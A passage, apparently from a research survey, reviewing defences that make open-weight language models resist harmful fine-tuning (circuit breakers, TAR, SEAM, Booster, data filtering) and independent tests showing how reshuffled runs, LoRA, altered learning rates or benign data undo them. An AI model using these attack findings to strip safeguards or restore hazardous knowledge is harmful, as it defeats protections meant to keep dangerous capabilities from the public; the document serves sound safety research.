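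Representation noising relies on the attacker's data resembling the developer's. It protected against five kinds of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the training, but those examples came from the same dataset as the training examples. Attacks using a different set of harmful questions could break the protection, as could larger updates with more data. The results were also sensitive to the developer's own training settings.

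*Circuit breakers* also redirect the model's activity on harmful text, but towards a direction unrelated to the original one instead of towards noise. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, minimise

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + c₂ · ‖k_new − k_old‖

Here h is the model's activity on harmful text and k is its activity on ordinary text and refusals, each measured before and after the change. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes h towards a right angle with its original direction while keeping k close to its original value. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. The aim is to make the model's answer incoherent if it starts to comply.

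Across ordinary harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, circuit breakers reduced the average compliance rate from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1, a much better trade-off than TAR's. But the attacks changed only the prompt or the model's internal activity, and Zou and colleagues assume that attackers don't change the weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, its compliance rate rose from 1.4% to 84.8%, higher than the ordinary model's.

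*Latent adversarial training* rehearses an attack on the model's activity. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two problems:

find δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimises L(h + δ, harmful answer)

find θ that minimises L(h + δ, refusal)

In the first step, the software looks for a small shift in the model's internal activity that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. In the second step, it trains the weights to refuse despite the shift. It applies the shifts at four layers, and only while the model is processing the prompt. To limit side effects, it also trains the model on ordinary conversations or penalizes changes to the model's answers to them.

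Plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B an average of 19.6% of the time before the extra training, 6.0% after refusal training alone and 1.8% with latent adversarial training added. The last version was also trained against shifts in the model's input layer, so latent adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

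These attacks also left the weights unchanged, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that their method made suppressed knowledge harder to restore by further training. It also helped remove planted triggers without knowing what they were, which ordinary adversarial training had failed to do in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The method assumes that an attacker can shift the model's activity by no more than ε. Fine-tuning also shifts this activity by changing the weights, but nothing keeps those shifts below ε.

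### Making harmful training damage the model

A developer can also accept that attackers will be able to change the model, and try to ensure that the result is useless to them. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their version of this idea SEAM. It minimises

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_harm, g_use)

L_unlearn falls as harmful answers become less likely, and L_refuse falls as refusals become more likely. The last term uses the cosine between the gradient of the error on harmful answers and the gradient of the error on useful tasks. Minimising this cosine pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions, where the cosine is −1.

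Suppose a model had only two weights, and its gradients were g_harm = (3, 4) and g_use = (4, −3). These are at right angles. An attacker reduces the harmful error by moving against g_harm. With a step size of 0.01, the weights change by −0.01 × (3, 4) = (−0.03, −0.04). Each error then changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient with that movement:

harmful error: 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04) = −0.25

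useful error: 4 × (−0.03) + (−3) × (−0.04) = 0

The model has become better at harmful answers at no cost to anything else. Now suppose SEAM has turned the useful gradient to (−4, −3), which makes the cosine −0.96. The same step still reduces the harmful error by 0.25, but the other result changes:

useful error: (−4) × (−0.03) + (−3) × (−0.04) = +0.24

Almost everything the attacker gains on harmful answers, the model loses on useful tasks.

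This calculation covers only one small step. The gradients change as the weights move, and SEAM makes them oppose each other only at the weights it is training, so it takes experiments to find out whether the conflict lasts. The unlearning term helps by starting the attacker further from the goal, so the attack takes more steps, each of which can damage the model.

Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to calculate for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of these derivatives by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change. Even so, the cosine term roughly triples the training time.

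Each attack on Llama 2 7B used 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps and was repeated 20 times. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, including MMLU. Both columns for each model are percentages.

| Size of updates | Ordinary: harmfulness | Ordinary: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Smallest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
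| 2.5 times as large | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 times | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 times | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 times | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The weakest attack didn't restore harmful answers and did only modest damage. The strongest ones left the model producing strings of disconnected words. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer had much effect on the model's general ability, which is good evidence that the opposing gradients cause the collapse.

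Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama 2's general ability by less than one point, and the model learned four harmless tasks about as well as the original. Llama 3.1 8B lost more ability, with its average score falling from 61.5% to 55.2%. The protection was also less reliable on newer models. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. By that rule, one attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, with scores of 12.6% and 35.5%, and so did one on Llama 3.2 3B, with 17.5% and 40.4%. Both models had lost at least a fifth of their ability, so an attacker might not have wanted either.

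SEAM allows for an attacker who has the weights and can choose the training method and settings. It still assumes that the attacker's gradients resemble those from the developer's harmful examples. That seems to hold across subjects, because a model trained on seven categories of harm also resisted attacks using the other seven. An attacker who tried to preserve general ability got the harmfulness score up to only 9.4%. But a model's weights can move in billions of directions, and some may improve harmful answers without doing much damage to the model. Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed to exploit such directions for future research.

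A customer's data can include a little harmful material without destroying the model. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, SEAM's general ability stayed at about 51%. Its harmfulness score reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary model.

### Reducing what each harmful step achieves

Booster aims for slower harmful learning instead of collapse. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty to ordinary safety training:

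f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

Here w is the model's weights, f is its error on refusals, and h is its error on harmful answers. The second h is the error after one simulated harmful training step of length α, so the bracket works like the one in PRO, the watermark method described earlier. If that step would lower the harmful error from 2.0 to 1.6, the bracket is 0.4, and with λ at 5 the penalty is 2. If the error would fall only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.5.

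Booster can reduce the penalty without making harmful answers especially unlikely before the attack. The model's error on harmful answers started lower than after ordinary safety training, but it fell more slowly during the attack.

Each training step requires three gradients: one for the refusals, one for the harmful answers and another for the harmful answers after the simulated step. Huang and colleagues simplify the calculation by ignoring how the simulated step depends on the weights, much as TAR does with its longer attacks. Safety training took about 1.9 hours instead of 0.5, but the provider only has to do it once, however many customers later fine-tune the model.

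The main tests on Llama 2 7B used LoRA to fine-tune the model on film-review classification data mixed with harmful examples. Training made 20 passes through the data, or about 2,000 steps for 1,000 examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, none harmful | 1.3% | 1.9% |
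| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 21.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7% | 25.5% |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3% | 50.9% |

When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, Booster also reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma 2 9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2 7B. The models' accuracy on film reviews was about the same with or without Booster, though this is a much narrower test than a broad exam. Booster helped little when the customer's data consisted of general instructions. The rate was then 36.7% with Booster and 40.7% without. The method is also sensitive to its settings, since raising λ from 20 to 100 increased the rate from 5.2% to 77.2%.

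Vaccine, an earlier method from the same group, trains the model to keep refusing while its internal activity is disturbed. It resembles latent adversarial training, but it uses only examples of refusal and doesn't aim the disturbance at a particular harmful answer. In the standard test with 10% harmful data, Vaccine only reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 33.7% to 28.3%.

Representation noising did even worse in that test, at 32.1%, although Rosati and colleagues had reported strong results for it. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues did the safety training themselves using LoRA, while Rosati's team started from Meta's finished chat model.

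Booster assumes the most limited attacker, a customer who only uploads data, most of it harmless, while the provider runs the fine-tuning and chooses its settings. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have these limits and can train on harmful examples alone for as long as they like.

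## Do hardened models hold up in independent tests?

Most results for these defences came from the people who invented them. Outside researchers have since attacked many of the same models and usually found much weaker protection than the original papers reported. In some cases, rerunning the original attack was enough to show this.

### Repeating the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested representation noising and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They chose these two methods because the inventors had clearly stated which attacks each should withstand. Most of the retests stayed within those limits.

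To test representation noising, Qi's team used the released model and the original team's code, data and settings, changing only the order of the fine-tuning examples. The original code presented the examples in the same order every time, so each attack could have only one result. Qi's team ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples differently each time. With the two larger of the three update sizes, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2 after the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine, but an attacker could do much better by reshuffling the examples and trying again.

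TAR's protection against biology questions had the same weakness. Its inventors had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps failed completely and that a third attack raised the model's score on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the model scored more than 60% in the best run of each, compared with about 70% for the unprotected model.

A little arithmetic shows why one failed attack is such weak evidence. If an attack works with probability p each time someone runs it, the chance that it works at least once in n independent runs is

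1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker needs only one success, and an attack that works one time in four has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. A tester who sees five failures can't conclude that an attack rarely works, because even an attack that works 45% of the time will fail five times in a row in about 5% of tests.

Both defences also did worse when Qi's team replaced the inventors' training software with a widely used package. With that package, the attacks made the model with representation noising as harmful as the unprotected one. Part of the difference may be due to a flaw in the original attack code, which trained the model to reproduce the questions and blank padding as well as the harmful answers. The original test also gave little evidence about unfamiliar requests, because 75% of its examples appeared in the data used to train the defence.

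TAR failed much more consistently when the testers changed how the size of the updates varied during the attack. They suspect that TAR works partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, so that huge updates wreck the model. Fine-tuning that avoids the instability can restore the suppressed knowledge. The testers found this weakness by plotting what happened during training, and nobody would have found it from the final scores alone.

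TAR's inventors also summarised their results in a way that made it look stronger. They had already found that LoRA largely broke the protection, but only two of the 28 attacks in the first version of their paper used LoRA, and the main table gave an average. Suppose a model scores 25%, the same as random guessing, after each of the other 26 attacks, and 65% after the two that use LoRA. The average is about 28%, which looks like almost complete protection even though any attacker who uses LoRA would succeed.

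For their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times with different seeds. They still claim 500 steps of protection, but that protection doesn't extend to LoRA fine-tuning.

### Was the knowledge gone or only hidden?

TAR is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge, but Qi and colleagues got the first released version to answer more than 45% of a set of biology questions correctly without fine-tuning it. They asked the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read its full answers. Its multiple-choice score on the same questions was near 25%, which on its own would suggest that the knowledge was gone.

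Tamirisa and colleagues traced this problem to their training data. The ordinary text they had used to preserve the model's general ability contained a significant amount of the material it was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, which no longer did better in the chat format. But Qi's team found that this version treated harmless biology questions as dangerous, performed worse on a wide range of tasks, and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused. It was also the version that failed in the repeated fine-tuning attacks.

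Fine-tuning on text that *doesn't* contain the missing knowledge is a more direct test, because such text can't restore knowledge that is gone. Qi's team fine-tuned the TAR model on biology papers from the set it was meant to retain, and its score on the restricted questions largely recovered. With representation noising, 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Earlier researchers had chosen or written these examples because they weaken refusal, but the examples contained no harmful answers. In both cases the model must have kept much of what the defence was meant to remove.

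Most other unlearning methods have the same problem. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added the public TAR model, for a total of 65. Five of their 11 attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's weights or internal activity. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

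The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions for six of the methods, using the best version of each. ELM is another unlearning method, and RMU + LAT combines RMU with latent adversarial training. MT-Bench, the conversation test, is scored out of 10.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activity | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
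| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breakers had the best balance of suppression and general ability, and they withstood the prompt attacks almost perfectly. But a few steps of fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge, a weakness that testing only prompts would have missed. A single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU gave no clear benefit, although Sheshadri's team had found that it made suppressed knowledge harder to restore.

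TAR was the exception, as only one of the nine fine-tuning settings the team tried raised its score by more than ten points. But the TAR models often struggled to write fluent text (their MT-Bench score was 1.2), so Che and colleagues regard their resistance as unremarkable.

Fine-tuning tests can also help developers who never release their weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of full fine-tuning and LoRA recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning can therefore give a provider a cautious estimate of what its model might reveal in response to prompts the provider hasn't thought of.

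### How much delay do the defences buy?

A test that stops at 16 steps can't show how much longer a hardened model resists fine-tuning than an ordinary one. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured this by fine-tuning versions of Llama 3.1 8B until they scored 60% on the WMDP biology questions. They repeated each attack with three random seeds and several learning rates, which set the size of the updates. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach that score. Rosati also led the work on representation noising, so the study partly tests his own earlier method.

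| Method | Starting score | Smallest updates | 5 times as large | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Representation noising | 33% | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | Over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, three of the methods held out for all 510 steps, so a researcher who tested only that rate could truthfully report that the protection had survived hundreds of steps. At five times that rate, RMU and representation noising failed after about 40 steps and TAR after 126.

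Even the unprotected Llama needed some training to reach 60%. At the three higher learning rates in the table, representation noising added only 10 to 23 steps to that training, while TAR added 46 to 96. These are small delays for an attacker who can easily run thousands of steps. The attacks didn't ruin the models either, since perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at most doubled in these runs.

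TAR's result is much worse than the 500 steps that its inventors still claim. The two teams used different versions of Llama and different attack settings, which may explain some of the gap. The ordinary model also started at 48% here but at about 70% in the tests by Che's team. The step counts are therefore more useful for comparing methods within this table than for predicting how many fine-tuning steps a particular model will withstand.

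Developers had protected another model in the comparison differently, by filtering much of the relevant biology out of its pretraining data. The model took 126 steps to reach 60% with the largest updates, and with updates a third as large it had reached only 48% after 510 steps.

### TamperBench

Testing a few settings by hand can miss a stronger attack. TamperBench, the toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, automates the search. For each pairing of a model with an attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one with the highest StrongREJECT score within the 10% limit on lost ability. The main experiment paired 21 models with nine attacks, for a total of 7,560 trials.

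Two of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six used harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal activity without changing its weights. The models had up to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B that the defences' developers had released, including ones with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR.

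Every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Simple methods worked almost as well as specialised ones. The most effective specialised attack averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning on harmful examples and 0.81 for LoRA. A high final score doesn't always mean that fine-tuning did much damage, though. Mistral 7B's chat model, for example, already scored 0.64 before any attack.

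Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and its 8B version 0.81.

TAR did best of the hardened models. Its highest StrongREJECT score was 0.12 below that of the ordinary Llama 3 8B, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of that loss came from failing to follow instructions, since 22% of its responses didn't include the letter of an answer. When the team used a language model to grade TAR's responses, the score rose only to 0.24, so the model had also lost much of its ability to answer the questions.

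The limit on lost ability is measured relative to the hardened model's own score, which makes the test less precise for TAR because its score is lower. The team used only 560 of MMLU-Pro's thousands of questions. On those, a 10% loss is about 25 correct answers for the ordinary Llama but only about ten for TAR, so chance is more likely to affect whether an attack on TAR counts.

The size of TAR's advantage also depends on the grader. The main results use GPT-4o mini to apply the StrongREJECT formula. With a smaller model trained to predict StrongREJECT scores, TAR averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks and the ordinary Llama averaged 0.76. TAR showed some benefit with both graders, but the size differed greatly.

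Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings the inventors recommended. On two of the models, four defences, including Booster, changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and its harmfulness score after the attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

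Some of these methods were not designed to stop such strong attacks. Booster, for example, is meant for customers whose data are mostly harmless. The team therefore tried a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and searched for the best settings for both the attack and the defence. Tuning Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. A tuned version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama's chat model. After the full-strength LoRA attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

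Booster may therefore be worth using on a paid fine-tuning service, but it does little to protect weights that people can download. TamperBench also focuses on fine-tuning, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity using fewer resources, without training it.

### What a sound test requires

Qi and colleagues use the rating system for safes as a model for claims about AI safeguards. A safe rated TL-15 should withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know how much protection to expect, even though the safe isn't unbreakable. The stated limits of a hardened model could be useful in the same way, provided that the developer makes clear whether they cover LoRA.

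Within those limits, the tester has to look for the attack that works best, using reliable software and several random seeds. The worst result matters more than the average, since attackers can choose their method. The tester should also run the same attacks on an unprotected model, because otherwise a slow attack can be mistaken for a strong defence. At least one tester should study how the defence works and design an attack against it, as Qi's team did after seeing what happened in TAR's first few steps. Anyone who claims to have removed knowledge from a model should test it with different question formats and fine-tune it on text that doesn't contain that knowledge.

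Running TamperBench's nine attacks with 40 settings each and five seeds per setting would take 1,800 trials for a single model. Searching with one seed and then repeating only the most successful attacks with several others would take less computing. The repeats would also correct for luck in the search, since the best of 40 results is likely to be partly due to chance.

A model can do well on a refusal test by refusing everything. Exams such as MMLU-Pro catch some of this, but few of their questions sound dangerous. A better test would fix the share of harmless requests that a model may refuse, as watermark researchers fix the false positive rate, and then compare how different defences handle harmful requests. The harmless requests would include questions from biologists and security researchers. TAR's second version would probably do badly on such a test, given how it handled harmless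 biology questions.

Tests of text watermarks have the opposite weakness. They control false positives carefully but mostly use changes that an ordinary user might make, at a few fixed settings. This hardly matters when ordinary fine-tuning already erases the watermark, because a deliberate attack would do at least as much damage. It matters more for encouraging results like PRO's, whose watermark outlasted an ordinary one in its inventors' tests. Representation noising also looked strong until someone else attacked it. Nobody can fairly compare the durability of watermarks with that of hardened models until PRO and similar methods have faced a search like TamperBench's.

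### Testing before release

Most independent tests happen after a model is public, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. Che and colleagues note that Meta didn't mention attacks on the weights in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

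The following month, OpenAI published such an assessment of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In a worst-case assessment, unlike in a test like TamperBench, the developer assumes that someone will get past the refusals and uses adversarial fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous the resulting model could be. If the estimated danger is low enough, the decision to release the weights doesn't have to depend on a safeguard surviving.

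This approach avoids the main problem with hardened models, but a developer that fine-tunes badly will underestimate the danger, just as the inventors of a defence can overestimate its strength. Even a good estimate can become outdated as training methods improve and people connect the model to better tools. If the estimate is worrying, it gives the developer a reason not to release the model but offers no other protection.

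Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example, since gpt-oss was still the only such case among leading models that Casper's team knew of in March 2026.

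## Is knowledge left out of pretraining harder to put back?

Most hardened models failed because they still contained much of the knowledge their developers had tried to suppress. A developer who trains a model from scratch can avoid this problem by leaving the material out of pretraining. Knowledge left out this way usually stays out longer than suppressed knowledge does, but someone who has the missing texts can still add it, often with less than $100 of computing.

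Unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning on examples about one virus can restore the model's knowledge of others. A model pretrained without the material has to learn each fact from the fine-tuning data.

### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

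1. A program searches every training document for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. This cheap search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter drops those above a threshold.

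The second stage is there because a word like "pathogen" also appears in plenty of harmless text. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing used to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text in the main phase and 50 billion tokens of more specialised and instructional material in the final phase. The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak filter" was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase it also used the classifier, which cleared about half of the flagged documents, so only 4.96% were removed. The full two-stage filter was therefore applied to less than a tenth of one model's training data, and the results below mostly show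 the effect of a crude keyword search.

Even the blunt search did not measurably reduce general ability. The filtered models scored about the same as the unfiltered one on the non-biology parts of MMLU and on tests of common sense and reading.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. On multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breakers lowered the score further.

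### Ten thousand steps

In the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on the restricted biology documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They ran the attack twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over defences added after pretraining.

They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, which contain little of the restricted material. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. We would expect this if circuit breakers had hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had never learned it.

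The 10,000-step result does not guarantee resistance to a better attack. All four runs used the same learning rate, and in tests by Rosati's team, a filtered model's WMDP score rose much faster with larger updates. Some of that rise may have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien's team suspected this of one of their own attacks, which succeeded on multiple choice but failed on the harder version of the questions.

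Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step run costs about $50 in rented computing, and they treat it as enough to reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the training data would be the real obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. They leave open how good that collection would have to be.

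### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model can also use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave each model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Circuit breakers made models much worse at using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breakers complement each other, and combining them also improved resistance to some other attacks. But no defence or combination held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

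How much this weakness matters depends on how easy the missing information is to find. A person who can look up the right paper may not need the model's help to understand it. On a hosted service the weakness can be useful, because the provider could connect a filtered model to a restricted library and give only trusted researchers access.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the restricted papers with errors, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. The models became slightly slower to learn the real material, but overall the method was no better than filtering, and it often raised their scores on the biology questions. The false papers may have taught them enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

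### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents removes useful text along with the unwanted text, and lets some unwanted text through. If a news story about a city has one paragraph on treating an infection, the filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge such as biology.

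Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" means one thing in a hospital report and another in a computer manual. In the milder version of the method, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model can't use it as context.

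Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on filtered data. For the largest model with the stricter token filter, an unfiltered model would need only about one 7,000th of the computing used to train the filtered model to be equally bad at predicting medical text, compared with one 30th for document filtering. At equal damage to medical knowledge, token filtering also did less harm to knowledge of biology.

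When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after the stricter token filtering as after the unlearning method RMU. After document filtering, it took 1.5 times as many as after RMU. Token filtering's advantage over document filtering was therefore about ninefold in the attack, down from more than 200-fold before it, so the 7,000-fold figure doesn't mean that the knowledge takes 7,000 times as long to restore.

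Adding even a few random errors to the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but that also makes the model worse at other tasks.

### Training against the subject during pretraining

Filtering only withholds lessons. The model can still pick up some medicine from the text that remains, and nothing in its training discourages that. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the discarded documents to push in the other direction. Most of pretraining proceeds as usual on the filtered text, but after every 50 steps the software takes one step that makes medical text *harder* to predict. Leaving out the optimizer's adjustments, the two kinds of step are:

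ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; filtered text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ; medical text)

Here ℓ is the error in predicting a text, and c, which sets the size of the suppression steps, was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The filter removed the most medical 20% of the training text, and the suppression steps used text from the most medical 5%.

This kind of step tends to damage general ability when used on a finished model. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps keep repairing that damage, except in medicine, where the filter has left little data to learn from. This is one possible reason such a crude method beat six more elaborate ones in small-scale tests.

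Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a large biomedical database, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. They applied RMU to the model with document filtering.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering + RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
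| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. It reduced general ability only slightly, though it reduced biology ability somewhat more than filtering alone did. The trend with size is encouraging, but it is based on one pretraining run per model, and the change in settings makes the last row less comparable with the others.

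The advantage also shrinks if the attacker fine-tunes for longer. On medical exam questions, DETER and token filtering were level by the end of a longer attack, which was still less than a thousandth as long as pretraining.

A low score before an attack is a poor guide to how long the gap in knowledge will last, as one of the side experiments shows. Training software keeps running averages of past gradients, which it uses to adjust each update. In a 224-million-weight model, sharing these averages between the ordinary and suppression steps made the model seem to know much less medicine, with its error rising by 25.2 instead of 8.1. Yet it then relearned medicine *faster*, needing 2.5 times as many tokens as document filtering, compared with 3.4 times when the averages were separate.

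### Why one filter lasts 300 million tokens and another 0.1 million

Document filtering resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in one study and 0.10 million in the other. The two numbers measure different things.

| | Deep Ignorance | Document filtering in the DETER tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology relevant to weapons | Medicine |
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | 1.03 billion weights |
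| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens | About 21 billion tokens |
| Removed | 8–9% of documents (strong filter) | 20% of tokens |
| Fine-tuning data | Documents on the restricted biology | PubMed papers |
| Test | Exam questions | Predicting more PubMed text |
| What the count means | Length of the whole attack | Tokens needed to match an unfiltered model |

The choice of measure probably matters most. Prediction error is an average over every token, and medical papers share headings, abbreviations and ways of reporting a trial. A model can learn these conventions from a small sample and quickly lower its average error without learning many facts. Knowing the conventions doesn't help it answer an exam question about a particular virus.

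The choice of data widens the difference. Glarou and Jaggi trained and tested on text from the same source, and picked the learning rate that reached the target soonest. O'Brien's attack used one learning rate, and the models had to apply what they read to separately written questions. The target in the DETER tests was also easier to reach, since a small model trained on 21 billion tokens doesn't know much medicine even without a filter.

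Model size alone is a weak explanation for the difference between the two token counts, since document filtering became slightly easier to undo as models grew from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. The counts are still about a hundredfold apart when expressed as shares of pretraining. DETER's 2.09 million tokens therefore don't show that it protects less well than Deep Ignorance, with its 305 million, and multiplying 305 million by 20 is not a sound way to predict that DETER would withstand 6 billion.

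### Filtering viruses out of protein models

If obtaining training data is the main obstacle to restoring missing knowledge, filtering should be weakest where the data are public. Protein language models are a good test of this. They learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Developers of some open-weight biological models leave out viral data as a precaution, but most of those sequences are publicly available.

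Maiwald and colleagues trained models of this type with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins.

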